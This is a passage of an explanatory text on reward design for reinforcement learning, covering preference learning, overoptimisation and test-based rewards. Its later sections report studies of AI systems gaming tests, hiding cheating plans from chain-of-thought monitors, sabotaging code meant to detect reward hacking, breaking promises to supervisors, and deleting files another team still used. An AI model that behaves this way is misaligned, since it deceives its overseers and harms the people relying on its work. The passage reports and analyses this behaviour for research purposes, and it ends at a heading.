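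The untrained model Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an excellent hidden score in the off-switch world, but only because it mistook the interruption square for an object to pick up and walked into it. A good hidden score therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe for the right reason. When Çağatan and Zhao told a related model to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, so some of the apparent reward hacking in untrained models was probably confusion about the task. Confusion can't explain all of it, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 without that instruction.

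### Watching what the agent does

Outside such worlds, the closest substitute for a hidden score is often the judgement of a person who watches the agent. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports ratings by two of its authors, who watched 257 video clips of simulated robots. The robots were trained on rewards mostly written and revised by language models. The two raters judged how fully each robot completed its task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked, meaning how close it came to what they would have expected. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's own scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

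| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple arm tasks (Meta-World) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| simple moving bodies (Gym MuJoCo) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| care of a patient (Assistax) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| humanoid walking and crawling (HumanoidBench) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The raters' judgements matched the benchmark well when success was easy to see, such as a drawer opening, but poorly for the care tasks and the humanoids. The raters were stricter than the benchmark about the humanoids. They were more generous about the care robots, probably because they often couldn't tell from the video whether the tool was touching the patient. The benchmark measures contact, so it is probably more accurate on that point.

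The benchmark scored the humanoids more generously than the raters did, and here the raters have the stronger case. The benchmark's walking reward is based on upright posture and forward speed, and a robot can achieve both while flailing. Nine of the 67 humanoid clips scored above 75% of the benchmark's standard for success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't an oddity of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both got comparable scores, so the problem is in the benchmark's reward.

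The study had only two raters, and both knew its purpose, although they couldn't see which method had produced each clip. Their completion ratings correlated at 0.83 with each other, but their naturalness ratings at only 0.54. The correlations with the benchmark are also imprecise, and the one for care tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.76. The finding that the humanoids moved unnaturally is more reliable, because 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and few people would probably mistake the flailing for a normal walk.

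The researchers also had an AI model, Claude Opus 5, rate completion. On poor policies, its ratings were about as close to the benchmark as the human ratings. On the best policies, they were off by 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human ratings. The model was therefore least reliable on the best policies, where a designer would most want to tell good from very good.

Some harms don't show up on video. Someone watching the care robot that pressed on a patient's arm with more than three kilonewtons of force might have seen only an arm reaching the right place. To catch this, a designer needs to measure the force as well as have someone watch the video.

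## Learning the reward from people or having a model write it

A designer can ask people which of two walks looks better, collect many such answers and train a neural network to predict them. This network, called a reward model, then supplies the reward in place of a hand-written formula. Designers can also keep their written reward but have the agent treat it as imperfect evidence of what they want, or they can have a language model write the reward code. All of these options depend on human judgement, though not always that of the same people.

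### Learning from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent and asked which clip was better. They trained a reward model on the answers and used its predictions to train the agent. During this training, people kept comparing new clips of the agent's behaviour, and the reward model kept learning from their answers.

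The reward model gives a number to every step in a clip. If the totals for two clips are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the rating system in chess, predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

With totals of 3 and 1, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7), or about 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gives to the person's actual answer. This is 0.13 if the person chose the first clip and 2.13 if they chose the second, so an unexpected answer changes the model much more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 88% to 84%.

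The predictions depend only on the difference between the totals, so adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change them. But it can change the best policy if the agent can end an episode early, as the corridor robot did when it lost a point for every move. The experiments avoided this problem because the researchers had removed early endings, though they did so because an ending can itself give the agent information about the task.

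| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | nearly as good as training on the benchmark's own reward |
| seven Atari games | 5,500 each | substantial learning on most games |
| one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | repeated backflips, landing upright |
| two-legged runner moving on one leg | 800 | learned in under an hour of human time |
| driving level with other cars in Enduro | about 1,300 | stayed level for much of the episode |

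The backflip is the best argument for the method, because it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for a backflip. The method was also cheap. People took three to five seconds per comparison, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of them would cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about \$25 for the computing.

The Atari results were more mixed. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, it did better than an agent trained on the score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car.

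For most of the benchmark tasks, contractors made the comparisons after reading a one- or two-sentence description. The researchers wrote the descriptions, and they judged the backflips and other new behaviours themselves. They also removed the penalty for effort from the robot tasks, because people comparing video clips cannot see torque.

### Exploits of learned rewards

An agent can exploit this limit. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post about the same work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight, which looked like a successful grasp on video. The reward model correctly predicted people's answers, which were wrong. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

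A reward model can also be wrong about behaviour that nobody has judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents in the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and they repeated the same volley endlessly.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this more systematically in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents started by imitating recordings of an expert and then trained on a reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. The combination beat imitation alone in seven of nine games. The researchers then took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward sharply while the game score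 collapsed.

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. If people keep comparing clips during training, they see an exploit soon after the agent begins to use it and can mark it as bad. The result is good evidence for continued feedback in Atari games, where exploits are fairly easy to see. Continued feedback would have helped less with the robot hand, because people preferred the clips that showed the exploit.

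People's attempts to be helpful also caused problems. In most of the experiments, a program stood in for the human and preferred whichever clip had the higher game score, and agents usually learned at least as well from it as from people. The human contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour that made no progress, probably for the same reason that bonuses along a racecourse can lead an agent to circle. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also marked the agent down for dying, although dying doesn't lower the game's score.

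### How far to optimise a reward model

Language-model developers use the same method. People compare two answers to a prompt, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the language model is trained to score well on that reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this training continues. Asking people at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from 90% of those labels. The researchers then optimised answers for a proxy's score and checked them with the gold model.

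The simplest way to optimise is to have the language model write $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers differ from the model's usual ones. For this method the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best of 10 answers scores 0.90, the best of 1,000 scores 1.25 and the best of 60,000 scores 1.16. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula.

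Random errors in the proxy can't by themselves explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus unrelated noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 above average on the proxy then scores, on average, 1 above average on the gold model. The gain is half as large as the proxy indicates, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. The fall therefore implies another kind of error, such as errors on answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

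Larger proxy models and more comparisons improved the results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. A penalty for moving away from the original language model didn't raise the gold score at a given distance from that model. In this experiment, the penalty acted only like stopping training earlier.

These figures measure how well a proxy copies its labeller, which was itself a reward model. They don't include the labeller's own mistakes, so the result could be worse with real people.

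Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average gain over the original model can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason for the second term is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and reveal nothing about the others. At best, the policy can pick the best relevant answer among those $2M$.

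If every answer is relevant ($p = 1$), the limit is about 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by only 38%. The formula also suggests stopping once $K$ reaches $\ln(1 + 2pM)$, which is 7.6 for 1,000 comparisons, because further optimisation can't raise the limit and may exploit the proxy's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. But the proof assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about which answers are good, so it doesn't cover the continued feedback that stopped exploits in Atari, where people judged what the agent had just learned to do.

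### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward by hand has usually tested it only in certain situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the agent should take this into account by treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and assuming only that it leads to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind.

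In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. Suppose she gives the target a weight of 20, each square of dirt −1 and each square of grass −3. She never thinks of lava, so its weight is 0.

The robot's program first works out how this reward makes the robot behave on Alice's maps. It then considers possible true rewards and calculates how likely Alice would have been to write her reward under each of them:

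$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto e^{\beta\, w^* \cdot\, \tilde{\phi}}$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is Alice's list of weights, $w^*$ is a possible true list, and $\tilde{\phi}$ is how much dirt, grass and so on the robot crosses on her maps when it follows $\tilde{w}$. The product $w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}$ is the value of that behaviour if $w^*$ is the true list, and $\beta$ is how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

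Alice's maps have no lava, so the lava count in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero and the weight on lava has no effect on the result. If the robot considered lava weights of −20, 0 and +20 equally likely before, it still does. The robot then reaches a new map, where a short route crosses three squares of dirt and two of lava, and a detour crosses nine squares of dirt. For simplicity, suppose the robot is certain of the other weights.

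| True weight on lava | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −23 | 11 |
| 0, as Alice wrote | 17 | 11 |
| +20 | 57 | 11 |
| average of the three | 17 | 11 |

A robot that optimises Alice's reward as written drives into the lava, and so does one that maximises the average over the rewards she might have meant, because averaging cancels out the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route whose worst case is least bad, which is the detour.

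In simulated grid worlds, a robot using this method usually avoided the lava, even when it had no lava detector and received each square only as a list of 50 numbers. It did less well when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target.

The drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar. In the table it gives up a possible 57 points, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason. The method also takes a lot of computation. To judge how likely Alice was to write one reward, the program has to consider the others she could have written and solve a planning problem for each. The true reward, or something close to it, also has to be among the candidates. The experiments covered only rewards that are weighted sums.

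The assumption about Alice can also backfire. If a coffee robot's test office contains fragile decorations and the designer forgets to mention them, the program treats the broken decorations as evidence that the designer doesn't mind. The method helps with things that were missing from the tests, but not with things that were present but overlooked. So the designer still makes the main judgements about what reward to write and which situations to test it in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hope that future robots will ask the designer about uncertain cases instead of always avoiding them.

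*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same idea to make the designer's work easier. Designers write a separate reward for each environment, and a program combines these into an estimate of the true reward. This avoids the common frustration of changing a weight to fix one environment and breaking another. In user studies with a grid world and a robot arm, people took 51.4% less time on average than when they wrote one reward for all the environments. The gap between the true reward earned by the resulting plans and the best possible was also 69.8% smaller.

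The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. Otherwise, the two approaches performed about equally well. In the grid-world study, participants also saw the path they were supposed to produce, so the task tested whether they could turn a known behaviour into numbers, which is easier than deciding what the behaviour should be.

### Reward code written by a language model

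Language models can write reward functions as code and revise them based on training results. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's source code, but not the existing reward function. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and Eureka trained an agent on each and chose the best by a separate measure of success. GPT-4 then received the best function and a record of how the values of its terms had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each search lasted five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task. This produced 400 reward functions per task, compared with about four from each expert in Booth and colleagues' study.

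Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks against rewards written by the researchers who designed the tasks. They report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, Eureka equalled or beat the human rewards on 24 tasks, which is 83% of the 29, so the reported figure appears to include ties. The comparison was otherwise a fairly strict test of Eureka, because the training settings had been chosen to suit the human rewards.

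Eureka automates the trial and error of writing a reward, but people still have to define success. The benchmarks already included a measure of success for every task, which was a yes or no for the 20 tasks with a pair of robot hands. Eureka searches for a reward that is easier to learn from than this measure, so it can't correct a measure that leaves something out.

Without such a search, a model's first attempt at a reward is often poor. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for small grid worlds in which an agent may have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The table shows how often trained agents succeeded.

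| Task | Original sparse reward | Model's first attempt | After up to three revisions | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Two mistakes were common. The model sometimes used the simulator's interface incorrectly, for example by mixing up the numbers for different actions. It also tended to write functions that rewarded routine steps. One function gave 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles collecting the reward and finished the task only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding, and it is the same mistake as rewarding the corridor robot for each step to the right.

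When revising a reward, the model received a diagnosis of what had probably gone wrong and a list of common mistakes. When it received only the success rate and average reward, its revised rewards reached 11.5% on KeyCorridor. With the list but no diagnosis, they reached 70.7%, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the list. In a stricter comparison, the model also had the list and a full description of the interface for its first attempt. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences between first attempts and revisions was statistically reliable. Writing four rewards and picking the best was also competitive.

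The people who compiled the list of mistakes therefore contributed much of the improvement. In the tasks in the bottom two rows of the table, the original sparse reward did better alone than with anything the model or a person added.

### Judging the behaviour from video

A success measure shows whether a package arrived but not whether the robot threw it. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds a model that watches videos of the trained agent. The method divides a written instruction into subtasks, and the model scores the agent on each one, explains what went wrong and revises the reward code.

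In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Early in the search, the robot delivered the package every time, but by leaning its torso against it. Its hands were barely touching the package, so the model changed the code to reward moving the package forward only while both hands were in contact. The robot's score for following the instruction, on a scale of 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 to 0.68. The robot trained with Eureka's reward scored 0.28 because it threw the package, and the one trained with the human-written reward scored 0.08.

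| Tasks | Reward | Followed the instruction | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | written by people | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.42 |

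On the tabletop tasks, success correlated with following the instructions. On the humanoid tasks, Eureka succeeded slightly more often but followed the instructions much less closely, so ranking the methods by success alone would have favoured Eureka even though it threw packages.

The figures for following instructions have their own weakness, because they also come from a model. GPT-5 judged the videos during the search and GPT-4.1 scored the final ones, and two models from the same company may well miss the same things. The written instruction contains the only human judgement about how the robot should move, and for the humanoid tasks the researchers wrote it. If the instruction doesn't mention something, such as keeping the package upright, nothing clearly directs either model to check it.

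### Do higher scores mean better behaviour?

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six of these methods on the same tasks with the same amount of training. REvolve, which keeps several populations of candidate rewards instead of only the current best, did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the Reward Design Agent did best on the fourth. Otherwise, no method was consistently better than another. Extra rounds of revision brought less and less improvement, probably because most of the later changes only adjusted the weights.

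The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, some from earlier methods and some of their own, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the point in training when its own reward was highest
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by how well the agent did the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search

After trying 24 combinations on four tasks, the researchers added five simple design choices to the Reward Design Agent. Across 21 tasks, the version that used the benchmark's own reward ranked first overall, and the version that ranked rewards by a model's judgement of images came second. These results suggest that much of the added complexity in earlier methods isn't necessary.

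But in the human ratings described earlier, no method, including these two, consistently combined success with natural movement on the patient-care and humanoid tasks. Higher benchmark scores are therefore good evidence that a method is better at finding rewards that raise those scores, but they are evidence of better agreement with human aims only to the extent that the benchmark measures those aims, as it seems to for opening a drawer but not for walking. The researchers expect stronger search to widen the gap between scores and human aims unless natural behaviour becomes part of the objective.

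People still need to check the work of automated judges. In the same study, a model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and people noticed the problem only when they looked at the clips. Some of the task descriptions were also wrong.

Describing the desired reward to the model in more detail may not help much either. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked the language model Gemini 3 to write rewards for setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and driving on a highway. They used the trajectory alignment coefficient to measure how closely each reward's ranking of 500 runs matched the true reward's ranking. Giving Gemini 3 an extremely detailed description of the true reward often produced no better agreement than giving it no description.

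Their own method gives language models a smaller role. Two models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a short list of things to measure, such as the share of the population in critical condition and the strictness of the rules. The weights are then set from preferences between imaginary outcomes that differ in at most two of these measures. This is close to Shi and Knox's procedure, except that language models draw up the list. The resulting rewards matched the true reward much more closely than those the language model wrote directly.

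This arrangement lets whoever answers the questions decide the trade-offs, and that could be the people the policy affects. But in these experiments, the answers came from the true reward or from a language model given a description of the aims, so the results don't show how well the method would work with answers from patients or the public.

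## Test-based rewards for language models

When a program can check the answer, developers can use a verifiable reward without human comparisons or a reward model. The US standards agency NIST reports that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train language models for complex work such as software development, and have begun to encounter reward hacking as a result.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes its reasoning models, explains why DeepSeek chose written rules for mathematics, programming and logic. The company had found that reward models are open to reward hacking when training runs at a large scale. Retraining them along the way also takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. For its first model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek used

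$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

with equal weights. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, where a program could find it and check it. For programming contests, a compiler ran the model's code on test cases prepared in advance. The format reward was for writing the reasoning between designated tags, and nothing in the formula depended on what the reasoning said. Over training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

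R1-Zero's reward formula also left out readability. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the right language. This lowered performance slightly, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer text they can read. The added reward is only a proxy for readability, since a string of unrelated words in the right language would earn it in full.

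Requests such as writing tasks have no set answer to match, so DeepSeek went back to reward models for those. It used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, as expected from the work on overoptimisation.

### What a test measures

Suppose a model has to write a program that returns the largest number in a list. The reward is 1 if the program gives the right result for three lists: (3, 1, 2), (5) and (0, 7).

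| Program | Reward | Result for (−2, −5) |
|---|---|---|
| compares the numbers with each other | 1 | −2, correct |
| starts from zero and keeps any larger number it finds | 1 | 0, wrong |
| stores the expected answers to the three tests | 1 | no answer |

The second program contains an honest mistake and the third doesn't attempt the task, but all three earn the same reward.

More tests catch more accidental bugs, but many are needed. If a program is wrong on 1% of inputs, it passes 20 randomly chosen tests with probability $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. It takes about 300 tests to bring that down to 5%. If the model can see the tests, adding more doesn't stop it from writing a program that stores the expected answers, because it can store 300 as easily as three. Hidden tests would help with this. Neither visible nor hidden tests check whether another programmer could maintain the code, or whether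 the program changes files it shouldn't touch, unless somebody writes a test for that.

Rewards that check only the final answer have the same limits. A random guess on a four-option question earns the full reward a quarter of the time, and a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning also earns it.

### Correct answers that earn nothing

A strict check can also reject correct answers. In *Hints, Critics, and Teachers*, Fu (2026) wanted to collect visual mathematics problems that were hard for a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, and had it answer 52,964 problems eight times each. The training reward counted an answer as correct only if the model introduced it with a fixed label, and 3.5% of the answers passed. When Fu scored the same answers by their meaning, 43.4% were correct.

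A set of "hard" problems chosen by the strict rule would have consisted mostly of problems where the model had written its answer in the wrong form. If the model were trained on the strict rule, it could raise its success rate from 3.5% to 43.4% just by learning to write the label, without solving any more problems. A designer who saw only the rising reward would probably think the model was getting better at mathematics.

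The size of this gap is specific to one small model and one label, but Fu found similar problems in grading models after training. A program that extracted answers by matching set patterns failed on all 141 multiple-choice answers that one trained model wrote in an unexpected form. It also scored some other models 19 to 30 percentage points too low because their answers were terse. Since the errors differed between models, the program's rankings disagreed with the corrected ones on nearly every pair.

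Fu therefore had another language model read each answer in full, without telling it which model had written the answer. Three passes over the same answers gave 40.5%, 41.1% and 41.0%, so the judge was at least consistent. It is better suited to final measurement than to use as a training reward, because a model trained against it could learn to exploit it. DeepSeek chose written rules to avoid that danger.

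A test can be uninformative even when it is scored correctly. Fu compared eleven training methods on an older test set, 69% of which was multiple choice with four options, where every model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The methods that did best on this set tended to do worst on problems from a different source, with a rank correlation of −0.74. Fu's tentative explanation is that the set favoured models that still guessed a single letter over models that had learned to reason and then committed to a wrong answer.

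### Passing the test without doing the task

OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, from March 2025, examined a model being trained on programming tasks, with a reward for passing the tests. The model found ways to pass without writing the required program. It often stated this plan in its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. In one comparison, a second model that read the chain of thought caught 95% of the cheating, while a monitor that saw only the actions caught 60%. The researchers then added another proxy reward, a penalty for stating such plans. The model learned to avoid the penalty by largely leaving the plans out of its chain of thought, but it went on cheating.

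It is usually hard to tell from a passing test whether the model cheated. *ImpossibleBench*, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published in 2025, avoids this problem by changing the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. No program that follows the instructions can pass, so the pass rate measures how often the model cheats. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark, which was based on bugs in real software.

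Like coding tests, other kinds of tests can have holes. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected past incidents from the benchmarks that developers use to compare AI agents, and sorted the underlying flaws into eight recurring patterns. They argue that designers should make benchmarks secure from the start, like any system that someone might attack.

### How cheating spreads

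Cheating on programming exercises does little harm in itself, and the greater concern is that a model that learns to cheat may learn other bad behavior too. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported an experiment on this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real training tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations that had nothing to do with passing tests. When it was supposed to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

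The researchers then changed the model's training instructions to describe cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Since the reward was the same in both cases, much of what the model learned from it seems to have depended on whether earning it meant going against the instructions.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that training models on examples of reward hacking that did only minor harm made them hack rewards much more often on tasks where the harm was serious. A language model wrote the tasks, and human reviewers judged that 88% of those with a loophole worked as intended.

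Cheating can also spread without training, when agents read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents.

| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| an empty record, and a statement that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| a teammate's cheat that had been accepted | 94% |
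| a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| a new task, after an accepted cheat on an earlier one | 70% |
| a new task, after an empty record on an earlier one | 32% |
| a network of 256 agents, with a neighbour that cheated | 44% |
| the same networks, with no neighbour that cheated | 2% |

The wording may partly explain the 33% in the first row, because an agent could take the statement about visible tests as permission. That explanation works less well for another of Vaid's results. In experiments that changed only the label on a cheat, most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". The rates range from 2% to 94% depending on the set-up, so no single figure describes how often these models cheat.

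### Siding with the grader

A model can learn the wrong goal even from a test without loopholes. In the CoinRun experiments, the agent earned the same reward for running to the end of the level as for reaching the coin, until researchers moved the coin. Similarly, whenever a language model's grader rewards what the user wants, the model can learn either to do what the user wants or to do whatever the grader rewards, and its answers in training will be the same either way.

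*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model follows its grader or its developer's leadership. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The documents for the other copy swapped these preferences. A model that follows the leadership should be more honest in the first case, and one that follows the grader should be more honest in the second. The researchers used training documents because a capable model may recognise preferences stated in a prompt as a test.

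They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run that included no safety training. In the main honesty test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
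|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% |
| late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. For most of their other comparisons, Højmark and colleagues measured gaps in log-odds,

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the two rates, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, the gap in the table grew from 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

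The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions more often followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that they had merely become better at absorbing information from documents. The trend was strong in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why.

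They checked the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader on one point of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

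The versions of o3 tested had no safety training, so these results do not measure the o3 that the public used. They are good evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model towards following its grader over a single training run. Varying the training tasks, the usual remedy for a misgeneralised goal, may not help much. Moving the coin in some CoinRun levels worked because running to the right then failed in those levels, but following the grader earns a high reward in every training task. Højmark and colleagues also point to evidence that instructions which permit the rewarded behaviour, like those in Anthropic's experiment, are only a partial remedy.

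### Cheating rates in 2026

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing results from its own test of cheating. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives, for 20 models, the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

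| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash also appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch article. Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests, though Faisal notes that it also sells private tests to AI developers.

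The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, far more than chance could explain, so frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of making models capable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly concluded from its own tests that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape how much a model cheats, as quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. But small differences near the top of the table mean little. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, and its upper end nearly reaches the figure for Gemini 4 Neon.

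A low average can also obscure a high rate of cheating in a particular scenario. A model would average 0.8% if it cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Someone whose work resembles that scenario would encounter cheating much more often than the average suggests. Even a uniform rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases of cheating in a million tasks.

AISI found different rates when it ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity exercises and counted any action that was outside the task or against its rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates of 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These models are older than the best ones in Gray Swan's table, so the difference could come from better training, easier tests or both. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues show GPT-5.5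 siding with the user in a conflict between grader and user because it took the conflict to be a test.

Readers can't tell from a low cheating rate how the developer achieved it, either. The training tasks may have had fewer loopholes, or the developer may have trained the model against cheating afterwards. A model that had learned to cheat only where the test doesn't check for it would also get a low rate.

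Asking models whether they cheated is an unreliable way to detect cheating. AISI found that models didn't consistently acknowledge cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described the action as allowed, and AISI accepts that some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

### Cheating at chess, or misreading the question

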